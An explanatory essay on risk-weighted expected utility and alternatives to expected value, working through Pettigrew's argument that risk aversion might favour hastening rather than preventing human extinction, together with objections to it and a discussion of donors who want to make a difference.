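# Risk aversion and alternatives to expected value when the stakes are catastrophic

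## Expected value, risk aversion and where a decision rule is applied

Decision theory is the study of how to choose among options whose outcomes are uncertain. Its standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Philosophers and economists disagree about this rule most sharply when one possible outcome is the end of civilisation. They define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. With so much at stake, even a tiny change in probability has a large expected value. A project that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million will almost certainly make no difference, but on average it saves 8,000 of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, and far more if people not yet born count too.

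Some people accept that arithmetic and fund the project. Others suspect that the average is the wrong thing to look at, and decision theorists have developed several alternative rules. Some of these give extra weight to bad outcomes. Maxmin expected utility is meant for unknown probabilities, and ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of admissible probability distributions. Maximin compares options only by their worst possible outcomes, regardless of probability. Cautious rules sometimes favour spending more on preventing extinction and sometimes less, depending largely on what the chooser is cautious about.

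### A birdwatcher's choice

*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) describes Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from each new species, however many she has already seen. At one nature reserve, Shapwick Heath, she is sure to see 49 new species. At another, Leighton Moss, she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and she thinks the two equally likely. The expected value of Leighton Moss is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50 species, so by the standard rule she should go there. Yet it seems quite rational for her to choose the certain 49 at Shapwick Heath.

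Expected value leaves room for some caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells a case about Jill, a physician treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will partly relieve it. One of drugs B and C is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but she cannot tell which. If a cure is worth +100, partial relief +90 and death −100, drug A has an expected value of 90 and B and C have 0 each, so Jill should prescribe A, even though it is certain not to be the best drug. But the rule does not allow accepting a lower expected value in exchange for safety, as Sheila does when she gives up one bird on average to be sure of 49. Risk aversion, in general, is preferring a sure amount of something to a gamble with the same average amount.

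The usual defence of ignoring risk in this way is that the average result approaches the expected value over a long series of independent bets. This defence is weaker when one of the possible losses would end the series.

### Two sources of risk aversion

Economists usually explain risk aversion by the shape of a utility function. Expected utility is calculated in the same way as expected value, but with utilities in place of amounts of the good, and utility may rise more slowly than the amount. Suppose Sheila's utility were the square root of the number of species she sees. Shapwick Heath would then have a utility of √49 = 7, and Leighton Moss an expected utility of 0.5 × √0 + 0.5 × √100 = 5. Seeing 25 species for certain would also have a utility of 5, so 25 species is the gamble's certainty equivalent, and she would swap Leighton Moss for any guaranteed number above that. A function like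 the square root, where each extra unit adds less than the one before, is called concave.

Moral theories can use this device as well. A total utilitarian takes the goodness of an outcome to be the sum of everyone's welfare, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they can logically let utility be any increasing function of that sum. They could therefore maximise expected utility and still be risk-averse about welfare.

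But the square root misdescribes Sheila, who enjoys her hundredth bird as much as her first. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak illustrates the distinction with two people who both prefer 50 dollars to a coin flip between nothing and 100. Alice needs exactly 50 dollars for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second 50 as much as the first, but he would rather guarantee himself something than risk ending up with nothing. A concave utility function describes Alice correctly. It can also match Bob's choice, but only by wrongly implying that he values the second 50 dollars less than the first.

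A wrong explanation of why people avoid risk can lead to false predictions when the stakes rise. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who would turn down, at any level of wealth, a coin flip between losing 100 dollars and gaining 110, which is ordinary caution. If a concave utility function fully explains their caution, they must also turn down a coin flip between losing 1,000 dollars and gaining any sum, however large, and nobody is that cautious.

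Buchak's own rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), represents Bob's attitude to risk with a separate risk function, R. For a gamble with two outcomes, expected utility and REU both start with the utility of the worse outcome and add the possible gain above it, multiplied by a weight. That weight is the gain's probability p in expected utility and R(p) in REU. R turns probabilities into weights between 0 and 1, never falls as the probability rises, and has R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1. If R is convex, meaning that its graph curves below the straight line between those endpoints, possible gains count for less than their probability and the chooser is risk-averse.

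If R(x) = x^1.5 and Sheila's utility is the number of species, then R(0.5) is about 0.354, and Leighton Moss is worth 0 + 0.354 × 100, or about 35 species.

| Rule | Shapwick Heath | Leighton Moss | Certainty equivalent of Leighton Moss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 49 | 50 | 50 birds |
| Expected utility, square root | 7 | 5 | 25 birds |
| REU, R(x) = x^1.5 | 49 | 35.4 | 35.4 birds |

Pettigrew regards an exponent of 1.5 as moderate risk aversion. Someone with that exponent would also take 72 birds for sure over an 80% chance of 100. Sheila would choose Shapwick Heath with any exponent above about 1.03.

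With three outcomes the formula needs more care. Call their utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, and their probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Then

REU = [1 − R(p₂ + p₃)] × u₁ + [R(p₂ + p₃) − R(p₃)] × u₂ + R(p₃) × u₃

The weight on each outcome is R applied to the probability of doing at least that well, minus R applied to the probability of doing strictly better. Nothing is better than the best outcome, so its weight is R(p₃). For the middle outcome, the chance of doing at least that well is p₂ + p₃ and the chance of doing better is p₃, so its weight is R(p₂ + p₃) − R(p₃). The chance of doing at least as well as the worst outcome is 1, so its weight is the remainder, 1 − R(p₂ + p₃). If R(x) = x, the three weights are p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the formula is ordinary expected utility.

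One of Buchak's gambles, for example, pays 1 dollar with probability ½, 2 dollars with probability ¼ and 4 dollars with probability ¼, an average of 2 dollars. With R(x) = x^1.5, the weights are 0.646, 0.229 and 0.125, and the gamble is worth about 1.60 dollars. The 2-dollar and 4-dollar prizes are equally likely, but the 4-dollar prize gets little more than half the weight of the 2-dollar prize, only because it ranks higher. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, likewise says that the probability of getting a strictly better outcome matters as well as the probability of the outcome itself.

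The two sources of risk aversion can lead to the same choice in one case and different choices in another. Suppose Sheila already has 1,000 species on her life list and cares about the length of the list. Under the square root, the gamble between 1,000 and 1,100 now has a certainty equivalent of 1,049.4, because the curve is nearly straight over that range. This is slightly more than the 1,049 that Shapwick Heath would give her, so she now goes to Leighton Moss. Under REU, the 1,000 species add 1,000 to the value of both options (1,049 against 1,035.4), and she still chooses Shapwick Heath. A large, safe stock of value can therefore nearly eliminate the effect of concave risk aversion without reducing the effect of the rank-weighted kind.

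Stefansson and Bradley (2019), in *What is risk aversion?*, object that a separate risk function makes attitudes to risk wholly distinct from what people desire. They prefer to assign utility to chances as well as to concrete outcomes, so that a person can value or dislike having a particular chance of something.

### Dominance and spread

A few comparisons hardly depend on anyone's attitude to risk. One option statewise dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Suppose that a free guide at Leighton Moss could always find Sheila five more species:

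| | Migration has started | Migration has not started |
|---|---|---|
| Leighton Moss | 0 | 100 |
| Leighton Moss with the guide | 5 | 105 |

Stochastic dominance is a looser relation, which depends only on the probabilities of the amounts and not on which state brings which amount. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance for some level. Here are two bets on a fair coin:

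| | Heads | Tails | Chance of at least 10 | Chance of at least 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | 100 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Second bet | 10 | 100 | 100% | 50% |

The second bet does much worse if the coin lands heads, so it does not dominate statewise. It does dominate stochastically, so anyone who cares only about amounts and their probabilities should take it. Buchak notes that REU maximisers will take it, provided that R always rises with probability. Maximin is the limiting case in which R is 0 for every probability below 1, and it guarantees only that a stochastically dominant bet is ranked at least as high as the alternative. For example, it ranks a 1% chance of 100 birds equal to a 99% chance of 100 birds, if both give nothing otherwise.

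Neither kind of dominance helps Sheila with her original problem, because Shapwick Heath gives her the better chance of at least 49 species and Leighton Moss gives her the better chance of at least 100.

The third comparison is the one that attitudes to risk are about. A mean-preserving spread moves probability from the middle of a gamble towards both ends and leaves the average alone. Each row below is a spread of the row above it, and every row has a mean of 50:

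| Chance of 0 | Chance of 50 | Chance of 100 | Certainty equivalent, square root | Certainty equivalent, REU with x^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 50 | 50 |
| 25% | 50% | 25% | 36.4 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 25 | 35.4 |

To an expected value maximiser the rows are all alike. A risk-averse person, of either sort, likes each one less than the last.

### Allais's lotteries

Rank-weighting is more than a second way of describing a concave utility function, because some common preferences fit no utility function at all, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, present his puzzle as a draw from 100 tickets, with prizes that are in dollars and smaller than the original millions.

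| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B because A is safe. Many of the same people choose D over C, because they will probably win nothing either way and 2,000 dollars is worth a slightly smaller chance of winning to them.

No utilities fit someone who prefers both A to B and D to C, however that person values money. We can set the utility of nothing at 0 because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary. Preferring A to B then requires that u(1,000) exceed 0.10 × u(2,000) + 0.89 × u(1,000), which means that 0.11 × u(1,000) must exceed 0.10 × u(2,000). Preferring D to C requires the reverse, that 0.10 × u(2,000) exceed 0.11 × u(1,000).

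The table shows why. A and B pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. Without that column, the two choices are identical. Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, the chooser should ignore the column, because adding the same chance of the same prize to both options should not change which is better. The same idea, stated for events instead of probabilities, is the sure-thing principle. *The Sure Thing Principle* (Jeffrey, online 2022) quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, who formulated the principle. A businessman is deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy now.

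REU permits the Allais choices. With utility equal to money and R(x) = x², A is worth 1,000 and B about 990, while C is worth about 12 and D is worth 20. (The exponent of 1.5 is too mild for these prizes, since it makes B worth about 1,017, more than A.) The column that is irrelevant under independence matters to an REU maximiser because it determines whether 1,000 dollars is a guaranteed minimum or an unlikely prize. Allais's tickets all have known odds, so this is separate from the dislike of unknown odds that Daniel Ellsberg made famous.

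### Refusing free information

The main objection to REU is that dropping the sure-thing principle causes problems when choices are made in sequence. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected utility maximiser never loses, in expectation, by looking at free evidence before choosing, and gains whenever the evidence might change the choice. Campbell-Moore and Salow show how the result fails for someone who uses R(x) = x².

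She is about to choose between A and B, and she prefers A. Someone offers to tell her for free whether her ticket is among the first eleven. If it is not, A and B pay the same, so the information makes no difference. If it is, A still pays 1,000, but B now gives her ten chances in eleven of 2,000, which she values at about 1,653, so she will switch to B. She foresees that listening would give her the same payoffs as B, which is worth 990 to her today, while not listening lets her keep A, which is worth 1,000. She therefore declines to listen, and would pay up to 9.90 dollars not to be told.

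Briggs (online 2020), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, also argues that such preferences can lead a person to adopt a plan that does worse in every state of the world than another available plan. If she is offered a bribe of 5 dollars to hear the information, listening leads to B plus 5 dollars, which is worth 995 to her, so she still declines and ends up with 1,000. But if she had taken the bribe, heard the information and stuck with A, she would have had 1,005 whatever her ticket.

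Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, agrees that it is irrational to pick a plan when a dominating one is available, but denies that a sophisticated chooser has one available here. A sophisticated chooser treats her own later choices as facts to predict, much as she would treat another person's. She cannot select "take the bribe and then stick with A" at any single moment, because her later self will not stick with A. A resolute chooser picks a plan and carries it out, so the dominating plan is available to her and she follows it. Only a naive chooser, who at each step does what looks best without considering what she will want next, has a dominating plan available and misses it.

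Each solution has a drawback. If the resolute chooser learns that her ticket is among the first eleven, she must take 1,005 dollars over a gamble she then values at about 1,658. The sophisticated chooser ends up with 5 dollars less in every state than she could have had. Buchak compares the sophisticated chooser to two players whose individually sensible moves leave both worse off through bad luck rather than irrationality. Buchak also concedes that anyone who accepts sophisticated choice but thinks it irrational to end up with a dominated plan has to give up REU.

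Buchak explains the refusal to listen by arguing that relevant evidence almost always carries some risk of misleading someone into an act that turns out worse than the one it replaced. For an expected utility maximiser, the possible benefit always outweighs that risk, but for someone who puts extra weight on bad outcomes, it may not. Buchak had suggested that such a person might still have a purely intellectual duty to look at the evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow disagree, arguing that if Buchak's kind of risk aversion is rational, avoiding evidence can also be commendable from the standpoint of accurate belief. The objection matters beyond the 5-dollar example because research into the size of a danger is often among the first responses proposed to a possible catastrophe.

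### Risk in what, and on whose attitude

All of these rules use amounts and probabilities to rank options, but they don't specify what the amounts measure. Sheila's case has only one candidate, but there are several when a catastrophe is possible, and the choice among them can reverse the ranking.

A flood barrier narrows the range of possible outcomes for the town behind it, so people who are risk-averse about how good the world is overall have an extra reason to want it built. For the donor who pays for it, the barrier is a gamble, because the money does nothing if no flood comes. A donor who is risk-averse about the difference her own gift makes may therefore prefer to fund a soup kitchen, even if her risk function is the same as that of the people who want the barrier.

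The amounts could also be deaths. Suppose a town of 1,000 faces either the certain death of one resident, picked by lot, or a one-in-a-thousand chance that all 1,000 die. The average is one death either way, but the second option is a mean-preserving spread of the first, so anyone averse to risk in the number of deaths will prefer the first. Each resident has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying under both options, so the two are equivalent when judged *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, but very different when judged *ex post*, by the distribution of outcomes that may result.

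Sheila can use her own attitude to risk when deciding about her trip, but an act that changes the chance of extinction affects everyone. Pettigrew describes two views about whose attitude to risk should count in such a case. On the first, each person applies her own attitude to the moral value at stake, so two people who agree about every fact and every value can have opposite duties. On the second, a single attitude governs everyone's moral choices, and it is based on the attitudes of the people whom the act will affect, perhaps with extra weight for the risk-averse. When extinction is a possible outcome, who those people are depends on what happens, and most of the people who might exist are not yet alive to have an attitude.

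## Three charities: does risk aversion favour preventing human extinction?

Suppose first that humanity has only two possible futures: extinction, worth 0, and a good future, worth 1. The chooser is risk-averse about how good the world is overall, and her risk function is R(x) = x². REU is then the square of the chance of survival. Cutting the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% raises REU by 0.91² − 0.90² = 0.0181. Cutting it from 90% to 89% raises REU by only 0.11² − 0.10² = 0.0021. Each cut raises expected value by 0.01.

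| Cut in extinction risk | Gain in expected value | Gain in REU, R(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|
| 100% to 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 90% to 89% | 0.01 | 0.0021 |
| 50.5% to 49.5% | 0.01 | 0.0100 |
| 10% to 9% | 0.01 | 0.0181 |
| 1% to 0% | 0.01 | 0.0199 |

When survival is likely, a risk-averse person will pay more to remove a small risk of extinction than expected value would justify, as people do for insurance. When extinction is nearly certain, survival is a long shot, and she gives long shots little weight. The two effects cancel out at an extinction risk of 50% with R(x) = x², and at about 56% with the milder R(x) = x^1.5.

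The difference matters when prevention competes with other uses of the money. Suppose the same sum could buy a sure benefit of 0.015, which people would enjoy even if extinction followed. At an extinction risk of 10%, an expected value maximiser takes the sure benefit, while the risk-averse chooser pays for prevention. If the risk is 90% and the sure benefit is 0.005, each makes the opposite choice.

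In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) mentions a 2019 lecture in which Buchak applied REU to choices of this kind. Buchak concluded that averting extinction should come before improving the health of people alive today, which should come before improving the chances of a wonderful future. Both conclusions fit the pattern in the table if extinction is the unlikely disaster and the wonderful future is the long shot.

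Every gain in the table is positive. With only two outcomes, a lower risk of extinction stochastically dominates a higher one, so she will prefer it however risk-averse she is, unless she follows maximin, which is indifferent between them. The answer can change only if some possible future is worse than extinction.

### A future worse than extinction

Pettigrew adds such a future to the usual argument for longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and to improve the lives in it. The usual argument is that this work has a higher expected value than any other use of the money. Pettigrew accepts longtermists' values and probabilities and changes only the decision rule.

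A donor with a large sum has three options. She can leave the money unspent, which preserves the status quo. She can give it to the Happy Future Fund, which reduces the risk of extinction. Or she can give it to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity. Four futures are possible:

| Future | Description | Utility | Probability under the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
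| Long happy | A billion years with ten billion people at a time, nearly all living extraordinarily good lives | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Middling | A long but mediocre future, or a happy but shorter one | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 |
| Extinction | Humanity dies out within a century, after mediocre lives | 10⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Long miserable | A billion years with ten billion people at a time, nearly all in unremitting pain | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |

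One unit of utility is a year of human life at the highest level of pleasure, and only human pleasure and pain count. The long happy future contains 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁹ units. The middling future is worth as much as ten billion people each living ten such years. The long miserable future has a utility of −10¹⁹, on the assumption that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good.

The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁵, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount. (Pettigrew describes this shift as one in ten thousand, but the formulas use one in a hundred thousand.) The other three futures gain or lose probability in proportion to their original probabilities. The Happy Future Fund therefore also makes the long miserable future slightly more likely, but it adds a hundred times as much probability to the long happy future.

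The effects of a donation to the Happy Future Fund, in millions of units, are as follows:

| | Expected value | REU, R(x) = x^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Long happy future more likely | +1,010 | +4.8 |
| Middling future more likely | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Long miserable future more likely | −10.1 | −15.2 |
| Total | +1,001 | −8.9 |

The donation has an expected value of about a billion years of superb human life. Pettigrew notes that using the same money to save a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of ordinary life.

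Under REU the total is negative, while the Quiet End Foundation, whose effects are almost exactly the reverse, gains about 8.9 million units. REU therefore ranks the Quiet End Foundation first, the status quo second and the Happy Future Fund last. The middle row still shows the insurance effect from the two-outcome case, since risk aversion makes replacing extinction with an ordinary future 50% more valuable. But almost all of the billion units came from a future with a one in 100,000 chance, and R(x) = x^1.5 gives that future a weight of about one in 32 million. The long miserable future is a hundredth as likely as the long happy one but gets nearly five times as much weight.

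Before anyone donates, the world's expected value is about 99 trillion units, but its REU under the same weights is about −1.1 trillion. Even someone with this supposedly moderate risk aversion would therefore rate certain extinction, at 10,000 units, as an improvement.

### Where the ranking flips

Pettigrew tests the result with graphs and does not give a formula for the switching point, but a little algebra on the model supplies one. Let p be the chance of the long happy future and s the chance of the long miserable one, and let R(x) = x^k. The Happy Future Fund raises p and s by the same small fraction, f. The weight on the long happy future is p^k, and it rises by about k × f × p^k. The weight on the long miserable future is 1 − (1 − s)^k, or about k × s when s is tiny, and it rises by about k × f × s. The two utilities are equal and opposite, so if we ignore the middling future, preventing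 extinction makes things worse whenever

p^k < s

With p = 10⁻⁵ and s = 10⁻⁷, that happens when k is above 7/5 = 1.4. The middling future adds a small term, 10⁻⁸ × 0.99^k, to the left-hand side, where 10⁻⁸ is its utility relative to the long happy future's. This raises the switching point to about 1.41.

The fraction f no longer appears, so the size of the donation hardly matters. Pettigrew finds the same when varying the shift in extinction risk from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻². At exponents of 1.5 and above, the Quiet End Foundation also stays ahead whatever the initial probability of extinction.

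The probability of the miserable future matters much more. If it were 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 10⁻⁷, the short formula would put the switching point at k = 2, but the ranking would not flip there in the full model, because the middling term of about 10⁻⁸ is already a hundred times larger than s. Prevention would stay ahead until the exponent reached several hundred, far beyond ordinary caution. Once risk aversion has removed nearly all the weight from the long happy future, the comparison is between the value of a middling future, 10¹¹, and the expected loss from a miserable one. That loss is 10⁻⁷ × 10¹⁹ = 10¹² with Pettigrew's numbers, but only 10⁹ with the lower probability.

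The same algebra shows how far each number in the model would have to move, on its own, before prevention beat the status quo again:

| Number in the model | Original value | Prevention wins at k = 1.5 if it is | Prevention wins at k = 2 if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the miserable future | 1 in 10 million | below 1 in 24 million | below 1 in 101 million |
| Badness of the miserable future, relative to the goodness of the happy one | 100% | below 41% | below 10% |
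| Utility of the long happy future | 10¹⁹ | above 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | above 900 × 10¹⁹ |
| Utility of the middling future | 10¹¹ | above 7 × 10¹¹ | above 10 × 10¹¹ |

At k = 1.5, none of these changes is large given how little anyone knows about the quantities. Nobody has evidence that could show whether the chance of a billion years of misery is one in 10 million or one in 24 million. The argument is more robust at k = 2, but a tenfold change in three of the four numbers would still overturn it.

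Pettigrew considers raising the utility of the long happy future on the grounds that art, science and philosophy have a value beyond the pleasure they give, with nothing equally bad to match them in the miserable future. By Pettigrew's estimate the Quiet End Foundation remains the better choice unless this multiplies the happy future's value by more than about 2.5 at an exponent of 1.5, or about 8 at an exponent of 1.6. (The algebra gives slightly higher limits, 2.9 and 9.)

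Pettigrew's graphs don't vary the utility of the middling future, which may be the easiest number to dispute. This future has a probability of about 99%, and one version of it lasts a billion years with ten billion people alive at a time. If its total utility is 10¹¹ units, an average year of life in it is worth only a hundred-millionth of a year at the highest quality. If the average were a millionth, the total would be 10¹³ and the risk-averse donor would support the Happy Future Fund at both exponents. Someone who thinks humanity will probably have a modestly good future can therefore be quite averse to risk and still want to prevent extinction.

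If the miserable future were more than about a hundred times as bad as the happy one is good, someone who simply maximised expected value would also choose the Quiet End Foundation. Pettigrew allows for this in the earlier draft, noting that some people think pain has a greater range than pleasure.

In that draft, the result also depends on how the probability taken from extinction is shared out. The Happy Future Fund takes six parts of probability from extinction and gives three to the long happy future, two to the middling one and one to the long miserable one. Pettigrew defends this more pessimistic split on the grounds that work on survival can backfire. Virologists who engineer more dangerous viruses to prepare for them may give a weapon to someone who wants to hold whole societies to ransom, and research on AI and nuclear safety may produce blueprints that could be misused in the same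 way. Under this split, prevention falls behind the status quo at an exponent of only about 1.08, even though the miserable future starts with a probability of one in a billion and the middling future is worth 10¹³.

### Two risk functions that agree about birds

The argument also depends on the choice of risk function. All of Pettigrew's tests use power functions, x^k, which are almost flat near zero when k is above 1, so they treat very small chances of something good as practically worthless. Other risk-averse functions do not. For example, R(x) = (x + x²)/2 meets all of Buchak's conditions and is almost indistinguishable from x^1.5 on everyday gambles.

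| | R(x) = x^1.5 | R(x) = (x + x²)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure number of birds worth an 80% chance of 100 | 72 | 72 |
| Sure number of birds worth a 50% chance of 100 | 35 | 37.5 |
| Sure number of birds worth a 10% chance of 100 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| Weight on a 1 in 100,000 chance of the best outcome | 1 in 32 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| Effect of a donation to the Happy Future Fund | −8.9 million | +490 million |

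The second function halves the weight of small chances of the best outcome, no matter how small they are. The long happy future is a hundred times as probable as the miserable one, so it still has far more weight after the function halves its weight and raises the miserable future's by half.

We could hardly tell from Sheila's choices about nature reserves which function she has, so we can't conclude that anyone with moderate, everyday risk aversion should prefer the Quiet End Foundation. The claim holds for people who also treat one in 100,000 chances as power functions do, and preferring 49 birds for certain is no evidence that someone does.

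### Making the miserable future less likely

A donor who accepts all the numbers still has other options. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object that the Quiet End Foundation prevents a miserable future only by preventing nearly every other future as well. The donor could instead work directly against the things that might make a long future miserable, such as the permanent totalitarianism, factory farming, war and poverty that Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention.

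Their argument does not depend on her attitude to risk. Any probability removed from the miserable future must be added to other outcomes, and a middling or happy future is better than extinction. Moving the probability to either of those futures stochastically dominates moving it to extinction, so it is better according to both expected value and REU.

On Pettigrew's numbers, with k = 1.5, a donation to the Quiet End Foundation gains about 15.2 million units by making misery less likely but loses about 6.3 million by making the two good futures less likely. A charity that reduced misery by the same amount without changing the risk of extinction would gain the full 15.2 million. It could match the Quiet End Foundation's net gain with only about 60% of the reduction, lowering the chance of the miserable future by six millionths of its current level.

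Pettigrew anticipates a similar point. If the Happy Future Fund can spend part of its money on improving whatever future there is, so can the Quiet End Foundation. In one test, both charities in effect double the chance of the long happy future and divide the chance of the long miserable one by n. With an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund ranks higher almost immediately as n increases. With an exponent of 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation ranks higher until n is nearly 5, and with an exponent of 2 it still ranks higher when n is 9.

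This answers people who want to combine improving the future with preventing extinction, but not Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, whose donor can spend everything on improvement and nothing on changing the risk of extinction. Whether that is the better use of money depends on what each kind of work achieves per dollar, and the model doesn't include those figures. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that the threats are hard to eliminate and could return over a long future, which is the best reason to think extinction would be more reliable.

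They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction in the way the model requires. Voluntary extinction would need everyone to stop having children, without exceptions or accidents, and even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement expects to fail. The realistic methods are violent or reckless: burning fossil fuels in the hope of a climate catastrophe, building nuclear and biological weapons for a future war, or rushing advanced AI. Each could fail and leave survivors in a hotter, poorer or more hostile world, or under the control of machines.

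Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't quantify this danger, but in Pettigrew's model even a very small one would erase the Quiet End Foundation's advantage over the status quo. The foundation raises the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁵. At k = 1.5, it would be enough for its methods to also raise the probability of the long miserable future by about 6 × 10⁻¹³, or one part in 17 million of the increase in the probability of extinction. The model rules this out by assuming that the foundation's work is peaceful and painless.

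Neither objection supports giving to the Happy Future Fund. A risk-averse donor who accepts both, along with the model's numbers and a power function, still has no reason to pay to reduce the risk of extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh acknowledge in a note that earlier extinction might be better than later extinction if those were the only options. For this donor, their reply supports improving the future but not trying to prevent extinction.

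### Rejecting a premise

Pettigrew does not recommend giving money to end humanity. The argument is a challenge to longtermism: people who accept its usual values have to explain why they should combine them with expected value and not with a rule that allows for risk. Asked for an overall conclusion, Pettigrew writes, "I confess, I don't know", and hopes that readers will neither redirect their donations nor abandon effective altruism. (Pettigrew also has a second argument, based on other people's attitudes to risk, which is meant to apply even to donors who are not risk-averse themselves.)

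The argument assumes that the right act is the one the correct decision theory recommends when applied to moral value, and that REU is that theory. It also assumes that each person may use her own attitude to risk, and that the model's values and probabilities are roughly right. Many people will be more confident that hastening extinction is wrong than that all these assumptions are true, so they will conclude that at least one is false.

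Some will say that the argument relies on the wrong theory of value. One could hold that the existence of intelligent beings is good in itself, but this would add value to the miserable future as well as the happy one. Pettigrew replies that we value human existence for what people can do with it, such as loving one another and making art, and that people never do these things in the miserable future. One could also count people's wish that humanity should continue, or a debt to past generations who made sacrifices on the understanding that it would. This doesn't obviously help, because Pettigrew thinks that both groups want humanity to continue in a good state, so the miserable future would disappoint them too. Including animals and digital minds increases the possible suffering as well as the possible happiness. A moral rule could forbid any attempt to end humanity, whatever the consequences,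 but it would not show that the donor should pay to prevent extinction.

Others will see this as a reason to doubt REU. Much of the case for REU is that it fits people's judgments about gambles like Sheila's. But hardly anyone thinks humanity should end to avoid a one in 10 million chance of a terrible future when a wonderful one is a hundred times more likely. If people's judgments about gambles count in favour of the theory, this one should count against it. Expected value has a similar problem, though, because it implies that the donor should let a hundred children die to change the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. It is also hard to tell how much of the discomfort with these conclusions comes from the rule for handling risk and how much from adding up pleasure over a billion years.

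Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give a case that isolates the effect of the decision rule. Two planets, Earth and a neighbour, will either both become utopias (70% probability) or both become dystopias (30%). A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. Humanity can go extinct now, or wait to see whether it develops the technology to reach the other planet and prevent civilisation there too. The technology has a 50% chance of working.

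With R(x) = x², the gamble on a single planet has a REU of 0.51 × (−100) + 0.49 × 100 = −2, so a risk-averse humanity would rather have both planets empty, which is worth 0. Surprisingly, going extinct immediately still has a higher REU than waiting for the chance to empty the second planet. Waiting leads to a dystopia there with a probability of 15%, an empty planet with 50% and a utopia with 35%, which has a REU of −15.5, while going extinct immediately has a REU of −2.

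Waiting is in effect a coin flip between a prospect worth −2 and one worth 0, yet REU rates it far below either. This is because the empty planet now ranks between the dystopia and the utopia, and it reduces the utopia's weight more than the dystopia's. Buchak defends refusing free information on the grounds that evidence may mislead, but that defence does not help here, because by not waiting humanity gives up an ability rather than evidence. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a strong enough reason to abandon REU.

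## The donor who wants to make a difference

The donor in Pettigrew's model is risk-averse about how the world turns out. Many donors who call themselves risk-averse are more like the one who preferred the soup kitchen to the flood barrier. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes two such people, each with $1,000 to give.

Evie is deciding whether to give $1,000 to reducing the risk of human extinction or to global health. Her donation has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of deciding whether humanity survives, but she thinks survival is so valuable that this option has the higher expected value. The health charity is much more likely to do good, but only a modest amount. Mustafa is choosing between the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets, and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats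 children for parasitic worms. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run, and that the malaria charity is slightly better on average.

To maximise expected value, Evie should fund work on extinction and Mustafa should give everything to the malaria charity. Greaves and colleagues report, anecdotally, that many people would rather fund health in Evie's position and split the money in Mustafa's, and that they often appeal to risk when pressed for a reason.

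The arithmetic supports them if the amount at risk is the good that their own money does. Suppose Mustafa's $1,000 would do 10.2 units of good at the malaria charity and 10 at the worm charity, if the charity works at all, and that the two chances are independent:

| | Chance of doing no good | Expected good | REU, R(x) = x^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to malaria | 50% | 5.10 | 3.61 |
| Half to each | 25% | 5.05 | 3.91 |

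For Evie, suppose the health charity is sure to do 10 units of good. A one in 10²⁴ chance of saving humanity's future has a higher expected value if that future is worth more than 10²⁵ units. Under REU with the same risk function, it would have to be worth more than 10³⁷. (If a unit is a year of excellent life, even the lower figure is a million times Pettigrew's long happy future, so Evie must expect an even larger future or think her gift more effective than this.)

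### Risk in the total and risk in one's own part

The argument changes if Mustafa is averse to risk in the total good in the world. That total is already enormous and very uncertain, and his $1,000 hardly affects how much it could vary, so this aversion gives him almost no reason to split the money.

Aversion to risk in the total can strengthen or weaken the case for Evie's gift, depending on whether some futures are worse than extinction. Either way, the near-certainty that the gift will achieve nothing, which was the reason for preferring health, doesn't count against it. The same is true under a policy of ignoring tiny probabilities, because the probability that Evie makes the difference is tiny, but the probability of extinction itself may be large.

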